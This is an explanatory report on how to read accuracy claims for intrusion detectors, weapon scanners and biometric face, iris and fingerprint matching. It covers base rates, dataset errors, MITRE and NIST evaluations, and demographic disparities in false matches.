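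*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is, and urged them to study false positives as closely as they study successful detections. A test report that lets an agency do the arithmetic would need to include:

- the detection rate for each kind of attack, at the threshold the agency will use;
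- the false positive rate at the same threshold, the number of harmless events behind it, and what counted as one event;
- the share of threats in the test data and the share the agency expects in service;
- the precision to expect at that share, and the number of alarms per analyst per day.

Harmless events are easy to collect, but by the rule of three, a test needs 300,000 of them with no false alarms to support a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In practice it needs more, because network events come in correlated bursts.

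### Errors in the public datasets

Organisations rarely share real network traffic, which is full of private information, so researchers mostly test intrusion detectors on public datasets. One of the most popular is CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The institute simulated office work and attacks over five days, then used software to turn the packets into about 2.8 million *flows*, each a statistical summary of one connection between two machines. Researchers routinely report scores above 99% on this dataset.

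Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the raw packets and found that the software treated a connection as finished as soon as either side signalled that it had stopped sending. The software then turned the leftover packets into a separate flow. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

The labels were also unreliable. The dataset's creators had labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's machine and the victim's during set hours, without checking that it contained an attack. The number of flows labelled as web password-guessing fell from 1,507 to 151 after Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and set aside those in which the attacker sent no data. One of the denial-of-service tools was meant to overwhelm a server by holding connections open, but a faulty setting told the server to close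 them.

These errors affected what the classifier learned. Two-thirds of the infected machines' attempts to contact their controller had failed, and the classifier learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Repairing the data raised the classifier's *F1 score* for botnet flows from 0.60 to 0.99 (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect). Overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the repair because large, easy classes dominate the average, so the overall figure did not reveal the problem.

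Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes*, also reported duplicated and misordered packets and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, documented further errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists three rebuilt versions of the two datasets.

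Even the rebuilt data contains a lot of repetition. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 384,774 flows (18% of the usable total) from a corrected version because they either duplicated another flow or had identical measurements under a different label. This left only 7,695 port scans (probes for open services), compared with nearly 159,000 in the original dataset.

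### Leakage and unrealistic attack shares

Repeated flows can inflate test scores because researchers usually shuffle all the flows, then train the classifier on about 70% and test it on the rest. A password-guessing tool makes thousands of nearly identical connections, so shuffling puts some in each part, and the classifier can score well by matching test connections to near-copies in its training data. Researchers call this *leakage*.

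Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how the train-test split affects results on the CICIDS2017 dataset. With a random split, the best classifiers reached an F1 of at least 0.997, in line with published results. When Campos held out one attack campaign at a time, so that none of its flows appeared in training, the best F1 fell to 0.596, with a detection rate of 47%.

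Leakage explains only part of the fall. Some held-out campaigns used tools missing from the training data, which made the test harder. The faulty flows and labels evidently contributed a great deal too, because the same procedure gave an F1 of 0.949 and a detection rate of 91% on a corrected version of the dataset.

Even without leakage, the random-split result would be disappointing in real use. Attacks make up about a fifth of the flows in CICIDS2017, so one of Campos's near-perfect classifiers, with a precision of 99.6% and a detection rate of 99.7%, must have had a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Its detection and false positive rates are almost exactly those in the worked example. On a network with ten malicious events in a million, its precision would be about 1%.

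Other datasets have even less realistic proportions. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which only 26.7% of the flows are harmless. A detector that raised an alarm on every flow in it would have a precision of 73% and an F1 of 0.85.

### Mistakes that recur across security research

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* why machine learning had succeeded in so many fields but was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems. They argued that it is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. They added that errors are unusually harmful in this field, that normal traffic varies enormously, and that an analyst needs to know what an anomaly means, not only that it is unusual. The methods they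 discussed are now old, but their argument that sound evaluation is harder than building the detector still holds.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers published over the previous decade at the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. In 73%, the model had information it would not have had in practice, such as data from the future. Unsuitable performance measures, laboratory-only testing and inadequate threat models each affected more than half of the papers.

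The reviewers chose papers that used machine learning prominently, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt where the text was unclear. Forty-nine of the researchers whose work they reviewed answered a survey, and all accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

Arp and colleagues then re-ran experiments in four areas to see how much the mistakes mattered:

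- An Android malware detector had learned partly to tell which shop an app came from. Researchers commonly take harmless apps from Google Play and many malicious ones from Chinese markets. When both came from Google Play, the detection rate fell from 96% to 85%, but accuracy only from 99.4% to 98.0%.
- A neural network for finding vulnerable code relied on quirks of its dataset, such as particular buffer sizes. At the same false positive rate, it found 82% of the vulnerable snippets, and a simple linear model found 96%.
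- Two systems for identifying programmers by their style had learned to recognise unused template code. Removing that code from the test files cut their accuracy by 48%.
- Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from an ensemble of neural networks, did worse than a rule that only counted packets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88% of the malicious packets in a recorded botnet infection and the rule detected 99.6%.

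The Kitsune result is the most useful for a buyer. The packet-counting rule did well because the recorded attack was conspicuous, with a burst of traffic just as all normal activity seemed to stop. Arp and colleagues did not suggest that the rule would catch a real infection, or that Kitsune could not catch other attacks. But if a packet counter can pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a more complicated product is worth buying, and running a simple baseline for comparison takes very little effort.

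Language models have brought a new version of the leakage problem. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for similar mistakes in security research that uses these models. It found that leakage was present in 20 papers and likely in another 27, which together make up 65.2% of those it reviewed. Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model's training data included the test data.

### Whether newer datasets are better

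The corrected versions of CICIDS2017 are clearly better than the original, as Campos's results show, but they can't add attacks that the original never included. After removing the duplicates, Zaro trained four detectors and set each to a false positive rate of 1%. They detected at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data. When Zaro removed a family from the training data and tested the detectors on that family, average detection fell to 76% for the best detector and 23% for the worst.

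These figures are not directly comparable with the 91% that Campos obtained on corrected data, because the tests differed. Campos held out individual campaigns but usually left other attacks of the same broad type in the training data, whereas Zaro left none. Zaro's figures are therefore more relevant to an agency that wants machine learning to catch novel attacks. But they depend on allowing a 1% false positive rate, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day on the example network.

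Moving a detector to another network also reduces its accuracy. Campos trained classifiers on CICIDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, which has similar attacks on a different network. The best classifier detected 68% of the attacks. When classifiers were trained on the 2018 dataset and tested on CICIDS2017, the highest detection rate was 63%, and two-thirds of that classifier's alarms were false. Campos used the uncorrected datasets for this experiment, so labelling errors probably account for some of the loss.

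New datasets can repeat the faults of older ones. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited a 2026 dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Excluding one category in which the attacker relays other machines' traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. The dataset's creators had also recorded each type of attack in its own time window, so a classifier given timestamps can use them to tell the attacks apart. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets gave a measured detection rate up to 14 percentage points higher than holding out whole recording sessions for testing.

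On held-out sessions, with addresses and timestamps removed, three of the four classifiers still detected more than 99.8% of floods, network scans and database attacks. None detected any of the signals that infected devices disguised as ordinary address look-ups and sent to their controllers. An average over all attacks would mostly reflect the more conspicuous ones, but a patient intruder is more likely to use disguised signals.

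Researchers can instead record real traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes MAWIFlow, a dataset sampled from an archive of real internet traffic from 2011 to 2021, which allows detectors to be trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. Real traffic avoids artificial behaviour but is harder to label. The archive's labels combine the output of older anomaly detectors, so a new detector that finds an attack they all missed would be marked wrong.

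### Testing products by imitating an attacker

Agencies buy finished products rather than the algorithms that researchers test on datasets. The best-known public tests of such products are the ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, a US non-profit that operates research centres for the government. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used.

For each round, MITRE picks one or more known hacking groups and writes a plan that imitates them, based on public reports of their attacks. Security companies pay to take part and install their products on a test network. MITRE's staff carry out the attack and record whether each product detected each step and how well it described what was happening. In a separate test, the products are allowed to block the attack. The evaluation is a scenario test, since the network is artificial and the companies know that an attack is coming.

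For several years, MITRE's ATT&CK evaluations of cybersecurity products counted only detections, so a product that raised an alarm at everything could have earned a perfect score. In the 2024 round, which imitated ransomware gangs and North Korean hackers, MITRE added harmless activity and began counting false positives. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors of ransomware* quoted William Booth, who runs the evaluations, as saying that some vendors had "higher false-positive rates than detection rates".

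Such a product flags a larger share of harmless actions than of malicious ones, so by Bayes' rule, an alarm from it makes an attack less likely. These products would probably do better in an ordinary office than in the test, because testers looking for false positives tend to choose harmless actions that resemble attacks, and most office activity doesn't.

The 2025 round included attacks on cloud services for the first time. According to Trend Micro, one of the participants, one scenario imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group known for staying hidden over long periods. MITRE changed the scoring to favour alerts that give analysts enough context to act on, partly to reduce alert fatigue. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* noted that three of the 11 companies blocked harmless activity in one test. MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker tampered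 with the trust between login services, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. The two look the same in the logs, so no threshold can separate them, and an analyst would have to ask the administrator.

TechSpective (2025) reported CrowdStrike's announcement that it had achieved 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. This is a good result, but a small test can't show that a product's false positive rate is low enough for a large network. If a test included 30 harmless actions and produced no false positives, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%.

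TechSpective also observed that, with enough caveats, nearly every participant can find a figure to support a claim that it won. MITRE publishes the detailed results but doesn't rank the companies, saying that organisations have different needs. This is reasonable, since an agency with three analysts can handle fewer alerts than one with thirty, and a single ranking wouldn't suit both. But customers then have to interpret the results themselves. Forrester found that many security staff struggle to do this, and Exabeam, a security company, compared reading the results to a Rorschach test.

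Participation has also fallen, from 19 companies in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew, saying they wanted to put the resources into their products. Exabeam suggested a less flattering reason, that a good result helps with marketing but a poor one means months of damage control. Both reasons may be true. Because of the withdrawals, an agency cannot use the latest round to compare several of the largest suppliers.

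The evaluations also cannot predict how many alarms a product will raise on an agency's own network. The agency can find out by running a shortlisted product for a few weeks with blocking turned off and counting the alarms. To estimate the detection rate, it can have its own testers imitate attacks during the same weeks, without telling the analysts when.

### Weapons screening

The same arithmetic applies to weapon scanners. In summer 2024, New York's police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The scanners use sensors and machine learning to distinguish weapons from everyday objects such as phones and keys. According to police figures, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

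If the knives account for all the real alarms, precision was 12 out of 130, or 9%. The false positive rate was 4.3%, more than forty times that of the example intrusion detector. Precision was still higher than the detector's, because about one scan in 230 found a knife, and real network attacks are far rarer. The 9% is also a generous estimate, because the figures didn't separate illegal knives from legal pocket knives. A station entrance with 10,000 passengers a day would produce about 430 false alarms daily, and an officer would have to stop and search someone for each.

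The pilot could not measure the detection rate, because nobody searched the passengers who set off no alarm. The scanners found no guns, which may mean that no scanned passenger was carrying one or that the scanners missed some. Evolv's chief executive had told investors earlier that year that subways were not a good use for the product.

To measure the detection rate, testers have to carry weapons through on purpose. In 2022, the BBC reported on a private test by a US research centre for stadium security, in which Evolv's scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but even the lower figure would be a serious weakness. Airport security services regularly run similar covert tests and keep most of the results classified. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives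 past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That figure reflects the performance of the staff as well as the machines.

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Evolv, alleging that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The complaint described a school where a student had carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner and stabbed another student. Making a scanner more sensitive so that it misses fewer weapons also produces more false alarms, and when the school increased the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

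Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said the case concerned its past marketing, not how well its technology works. Like other vendors, it argues that no scanner is perfect and that screening should be one of several layers of security.

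The argument about layers is sound for false alarms but weaker for misses. A guard who checks a bag can clear an innocent person in a minute or so, though the search is still a delay and an intrusion. But if guards search only the people the scanner flags, and the scanner misses 42% of large knives, the two layers together can stop at most 58%. To catch the rest, a venue also needs to check people who set off no alarm, such as through random searches, and to test how often those checks find a weapon.

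## Accuracy of biometric matching

Biometric logins, unlike intrusion detectors, have a federal limit on how often they may let in the wrong person. The limit is in SP 800-63B-4, the July 2025 authentication volume of NIST's identity guidelines. The volume covers people returning to an online account, not entry to buildings. A companion volume covers first identity checks such as Login.gov's.

### The accuracy rules

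In the wording of Temoshok and colleagues, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Their main rules on matching are these:

| Subject | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, against zero-effort impostors | Shall |
| Threshold | One fixed setting for everybody | Shall |
| Test method | The international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Shall |
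| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Should |
| Voice comparison | Banned | Shall not |
| Physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret | Always needed as well as the biometric | Shall |
| Non-biometric alternative | Always on offer | Shall |

A login system that rejected one in five genuine users would fall short of a recommendation but would not break any rule. This is tolerable only because users must have another way to log in.

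The demographic categories must include sex and skin tone "when these factors affect biometric performance", and a tester can find out whether they do only by measuring each group separately. Age is not required, although it greatly affects false matches.

Temoshok and colleagues judge it infeasible to set a different threshold for each group. The single threshold must therefore be strict enough for the group with the highest false match rate. As a result, members of other groups are falsely rejected more often than the security of their own accounts requires.

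### Testing every group

The limit applies to every demographic group, so by the rule of three a tester needs 30,000 error-free comparisons for each one. Two sexes and three bands of skin tone would make six groups, which would require 180,000 comparisons. If each person appeared in only one comparison, the test would need 360,000 volunteers.

Testers need fewer volunteers if they compare everyone in a group with everyone else, since 250 people make 31,125 pairs. But each face appears in 249 of those pairs, so a few people who resemble many others could produce most of the false matches. The 31,125 comparisons therefore provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

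A system that only just met the limit would make three false matches on average in 30,000 comparisons, so it would nearly always make at least one. Even a system with a tenth of the allowed false match rate would have only a 74% chance of making no false matches in one group, and a 17% chance of making none in any of the six. A tester can allow for the occasional false match by using a larger sample. With one false match, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 comparisons.

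How a tester pairs people can matter more than the number of pairs. The rule doesn't specify whether the impostor has to belong to the same group as the account holder. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, advises comparing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. It estimates that strangers from different groups are perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to match than strangers from the same group. If a tester drew pairs at random from eight equally large groups, only one pair in eight would come from the same group, and the measured FMR would be roughly five to seven times lower than if every pair did. Before relying on a vendor's FMR, an agency should ask how the vendor formed the pairs.

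### Attempt limits

An FMR applies to one comparison, but someone holding a stolen phone can try repeatedly. Temoshok and colleagues require the system to wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt after five consecutive failures, and to disable biometric login after 50. If the system has presentation attack detection (PAD), which tries to recognise photos and masks, the limits rise to 10 and 100.

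With an FMR of exactly 1 in 10,000 and independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

An attacker's chance of a false match is about 0.5% with 50 attempts. The enforced delays would add only 45 minutes to an attack of 100 attempts. For comparison, 100 guesses at a fixed six-digit code succeed one time in 10,000, so the biometric on its own is about a hundred times weaker. Much of the protection comes from requiring a physical authenticator as well, since a remote attacker without the phone cannot attempt a match.

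Repeated attempts by the same impostor are not independent. Someone who looks nothing like the phone's owner will probably fail all 100 times, while the owner's sister may get in on the first try. For a randomly chosen stranger, the chance of at least one success is still at most 1%, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt. That limit doesn't apply to relatives, who are also the people most likely to be holding the phone.

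Allowing twice as many attempts on systems with PAD roughly doubles the risk that the system will accept a stranger's own live face. Temoshok and colleagues justify the higher limit by the protection that PAD gives against fakes, but PAD doesn't reduce this risk because a live face is not a fake.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The main public evidence on matching accuracy comes from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST runs developers' software on images that the developers never see. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) describes a limit of one entry every four months. This is a useful safeguard because developers could otherwise learn from the test by submitting many slightly different versions and keeping the one that scored best.

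The 1:1 test measures verification. NIST runs the software on many pairs of photos of different people and finds the threshold that produces a chosen false match rate (FMR), such as one in a million. It then runs pairs showing the same person and measures the share that score below that threshold, which is the false non-match rate (FNMR). Using the same FMR for every developer allows a fair comparison of their FNMRs.

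Comparing raw similarity scores from different developers is meaningless. NIST points out that some developers score similarity from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that a score is not the probability that two photos match. The scale can also change between versions of the same product, so an agency's error rates may change if it installs an update and keeps its old threshold.

The 1:N test measures identification. NIST builds a gallery and searches it for people who are in it to measure the false-negative identification rate (the miss rate), and for people who are not in it to measure the false-positive identification rate (the false alarm rate).

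Police investigators often search without a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, and a person examines them. When the person in the photo is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so the false alarm rate is 100% by design. NIST publishes separate rankings for this use, based on whether the right person appears in the list. A good score in these rankings doesn't mean the software can be trusted to act alone. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match. Algorithms have improved since, but the same caution applies to any product advertised by its ranking without a threshold.

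### Results in 2026

Developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the 1:1 test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A new entry from Iris ID ranked 112th on pairs of photos taken at border crossings, wrongly rejecting 1.08% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in a million. That FMR is a hundred times stricter than the login rules require, and the FNMR is well under the recommended 5%. More than a hundred algorithms did at least as well, so the overall limits are easy to meet on stored photographs of this quality.

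Rankings depend on the kind of photo. The American company ROC came fourth on mugshots and fifth on border photos, but 14th when one of the faces was turned at least 45 degrees from the camera. An agency matching street photos would learn more from the ranking on turned faces than from the one on mugshots.

The leaders in the 1:N test are close together and change often. In August, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) described narrowing gaps between vendors. A month later, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had climbed to the top ranks.

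The French company IDEMIA has one of the longest records at this level. Its algorithm correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a 2023 test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a 0.15% miss rate for one of NEC's leading algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had again ranked first on a gallery of 12 million, and that its errors in matching visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates. When the leading algorithms miss only one or two searches in a thousand, a buyer has little reason to prefer the first-ranked algorithm to the fifth, and differences in false alarms between groups may matter far more.

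In October, NIST tightened entry to its 1:N test by requiring new participants to reach a minimum accuracy in 1:1 verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). It had already asked developers in 2019 to demonstrate high 1:1 accuracy first. The requirement is a sensible filter because software that confuses two photos too often will do worse against millions. However, it is only a condition for entering the test and doesn't certify that a product is fit for an agency to use.

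NIST runs similar tests for irises and fingerprints. In NIST's *IREX 10*, iris software searches for people in a gallery of half a million. The May 2026 results for one algorithm show what a second eye adds:

| Images per person | Miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate | Miss rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 0.51% | 0.61% |
| One eye | 1.2% | 11.3% |

NIST found that cutting false alarms tenfold made the algorithm miss more than nine times as many people when it used one eye, but hardly any more when it used both. A second eye gives the software more detail for telling strangers apart, so an agency can set a stricter threshold without missing many more people. It helps less with bad pictures, because the camera usually captures both eyes at once and a blink spoils both images.

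Fingerprint matching can be more accurate still. Identy's software missed only 0.01% of people at a 0.1% false alarm rate when using all ten fingers, according to Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results*. These tests used different galleries and images, so the figures are not a strict ranking of faces, irises and fingers.

### Why searching a gallery is harder

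In a search for someone who isn't enrolled, the software has to reject all *N* people in the gallery. If each comparison has the same FMR and the comparisons are independent, the chance that the software gets all of them right is (1 − FMR)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

| FMR | Gallery of 10,000 | Gallery of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Practically certain (100 false matches on average) |
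| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

With a million people enrolled, holding false alarms to 1% requires a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 300 million comparisons without a false match, which is one reason so few organisations can test identification properly.

When *N* × FMR is small, the formula reduces to about *N* × FMR, so a gallery ten times larger produces about ten times as many false alarms. NIST gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alarms. If one real cheat walks in each day and the system always detects them, only one alarm in six is correct, which is the same base-rate problem found in intrusion detection.

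The formula assumes independence, and real searches violate it in several ways. One is that people differ in how easily they match others. Suppose half the public had an FMR of 2 in 10,000 and the other half never falsely matched anyone. The average FMR would still be 1 in 10,000, but in a gallery of 10,000, 43% of searches would produce a false match, compared with 63% in the table. For people in the first half, the rate would be 86%.

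The software also may not make *N* separate comparisons. Some developers adjust each score according to the other scores in the same search. Others link similar faces in the gallery into a network, called a graph, and compare the new photo only with the faces along a path through it. With some of these algorithms, the false alarm rate stays roughly flat as the gallery grows, so nobody can reliably predict identification errors from a 1:1 test alone. NIST advises testing the search system itself.

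### How NIST measures demographic differences

For its 1:N demographic test, NIST uses a gallery of about 728,000 border photos of some 350,000 adults, and searches it with about 858,000 better photos taken at application offices. It divides people by sex and by four regions of birth: East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. The records don't contain ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth as a proxy and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. The results are therefore less informative about mixed populations such as those of London or New York.

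NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produce a false alarm. It then measures the false alarm rate for other groups at the same threshold. For one algorithm, the rate among East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so about two in five searches returned a stranger. Among West African women, it was 19 times as high. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

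These ratios are affected by how many women from each group were in the gallery. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. Adjusting for the number enrolled from each group still leaves a gap of at least 60-fold. West African women were the smallest group, and the same adjustment raises their gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold.

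A small group can account for most of the false matches if its false match rate (FMR) is higher. In NIST's illustration, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and women and men never match each other. Searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not enrolled produce about 200 false matches for the women and eight for the men.

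To sum up the spread, NIST uses two measures from an international standard on demographic testing. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income and which is zero when all groups have the same error rate. The other divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

worst rate / (*e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If seven groups have a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the eighth has 0.8%, the measure is about 6. Both measures describe only how uneven the errors are. An algorithm with an FMR of 1 in 1,000 for every group would get a perfect score but fail the login rules. If the FMR instead ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million across groups, the algorithm would pass easily despite looking very unequal. An agency therefore needs the worst group's error rate as well as the ratio.

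### Whether the best algorithms have solved the problem

Vendors of the leading algorithms suggest that demographic differences no longer matter much. IDEMIA Public Security advertises "top tier" fairness for false alarms. In *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, the American company Paravision cites a 2023 NIST result in which its false non-match rate stayed below 0.65% for every demographic group at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

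Paravision's figure is good, but it covers false rejections, where differences between groups are usually small, and not false matches, where they are larger. Paravision claims the lowest worst-case false match rate of any developer by a substantial margin, but that comparison doesn't show how low the rate is.

NIST agrees that leading algorithms are very accurate, that some developers have reduced demographic differences since 2019, and that a few algorithms are largely insensitive to demographics. But it finds that leading algorithms still generally produce more false positives for women, African and Asian faces, the old, and the very young. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that these disparities persisted in the latest 1:1 results.

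One algorithm from Innovatrics, a Slovak company whose software is among the most accurate in the 1:1 test, shows how wide they can be. At a threshold with a nominal FMR of about 1 in 33,000, NIST measured these rates between strangers of the same sex, age band and country of birth:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
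| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

At this setting, the average rate over everyone is well within the limit in the login rules, but the rate for the Nigerian women is about 140 times the limit. Comparing people of the same age and nationality is a demanding test, and it isn't clear that the login rules require it. But the test is realistic for a stolen phone, since thieves may well live in the same neighbourhood as their victims, and for families it is more realistic than comparing people at random.

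Canmetin and colleagues, writing in *Tech Policy Press*, argue that the images in NIST's benchmark are too good to represent real deployments. NIST replies that the large differences in false positives appear even with well-lit frontal portraits, so bad photography can't be their main cause. It attributes them to training data that lacks diversity and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false positives.

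NIST's reply is convincing on false positives, but it doesn't answer much of the criticism. NIST acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out whether poor photos widen or narrow the differences in false positives. Poor photos also increase false negatives, sometimes unevenly. A camera can underexpose darker skin, and one mounted too low photographs tall people at an angle. Someone relying only on portrait results could miss both problems.

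The disparities are therefore negligible for some algorithms and some uses, but an agency can't infer this from a high overall ranking. In verification, a high FMR for a group mainly makes that group's own accounts less secure, but in a search of passers-by against a watchlist, where almost nobody is on the list, it leads police or guards to stop innocent people. NIST recommends testing the system that will be used and setting its threshold by the group with the most false positives. This increases misses, and the iris results show that the increase can be trivial or severe depending on the quality of the biometric.

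### Threshold settings in British police systems

Tests that Britain's National Physical Laboratory published in 2023 show how much the match threshold affects accuracy. They covered the live face recognition system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. With a watchlist of 10,000 people and a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the listed volunteers who walked past and raised a false alarm for about one in 6,000 people who were not on the list. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting. At lower thresholds, the system raised significantly more false alarms for Black people than for White or Asian people.

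The finding at 0.6 is only partly reassuring, because a strict threshold produces few errors to compare. Suppose a test recorded 13 false alarms for one group and seven for another of equal size. The first group's rate would be nearly double, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. A test with so few errors can therefore miss a real difference between groups. The police can say with more confidence that false alarms were rare for everyone.

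The second set of tests covered software for searching the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from forces across the country. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the test gallery returned a false match for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The combined rate for Black people hides a large difference between women, at 9.9%, and men, at 0.4%.

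The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of these results. The change had greatly reduced the disparity, but they had reversed it a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

That fall doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, since some of the missing matches must have been wrong. To judge the trade-off, the police would need to know how often the extra candidates led to the right person and how often officers pursued a wrong one. Officers review the candidates before acting, which makes a low threshold easier to defend than it would be for an automatic alarm. But the lower threshold still puts Black women under review far more often than White people, and a reviewer shown a close lookalike can make the same mistake as the software.

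Raising a threshold can also reduce the harm from false matches without making the system fairer in relative terms. If a higher threshold cut every group's false match rate tenfold, the rate for Black people would fall from 5.5% to 0.55% and the rate for White people from 0.04% to 0.004%, but the ratio between the groups would still be about 140 to 1.

### Laboratory scores and live volunteers

NIST's tests used photographs already taken at real border posts, police stations and visa offices. In live use, much of the difficulty is in capturing a usable image. NIST found that dropping the worst 1% of iris searches by image quality cut misses by almost 20%, and it attributes such images to people blinking, moving or looking away. A service that lets people photograph themselves will collect many similarly poor face images.

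This helps explain why more than a hundred algorithms falsely reject about 1% of people or fewer in NIST's border test, while the best product in GSA's trial, where people used their own phones, rejected 10.5%. The 10.5% also includes failures of the document and liveness checks, so a buyer can't tell from it which part of the product to change.

Even among tests with volunteers, the setting makes a large difference. Paravision cites a 100% success rate across sexes, races and skin tones in DHS's Biometric Technology Rallies of 2021 and 2022, where dedicated cameras photographed volunteers as they walked through a test facility. Those conditions are closer to an airport gate than to someone using a phone at home in dim light. A perfect score for a demographic group of 50 people is also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 6%.

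DHS set up the Remote Identity Validation Rally to test the steps of an online identity check separately. In the selfie-to-document track, which covers only matching, systems compare volunteers' phone selfies with the photos on identity documents, and DHS sets goals for their error rates. Other tracks cover document checks and attacks with fakes. Because the tracks are separate, a developer can't blame a poor matching score on the liveness check. Matching a selfie to a document is harder than comparing two border photos, because the picture on a driving licence is small, may be years old, and often lies under a hologram or printed pattern.

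The first round of this track covered 16 systems. An agency could use such results to set a realistic contract requirement, even without knowing which company achieved them. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, that DHS has used tougher datasets for the second Rally and published benchmarks that include selfie matching. DHS plans to repeat the tests and name the systems in the third Rally, which would let buyers compare products directly. Until then, an agency can ask each bidder whether it took part and make disclosure of its results a condition of the contract.

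## Robustness of threat detectors against evasion and tampering

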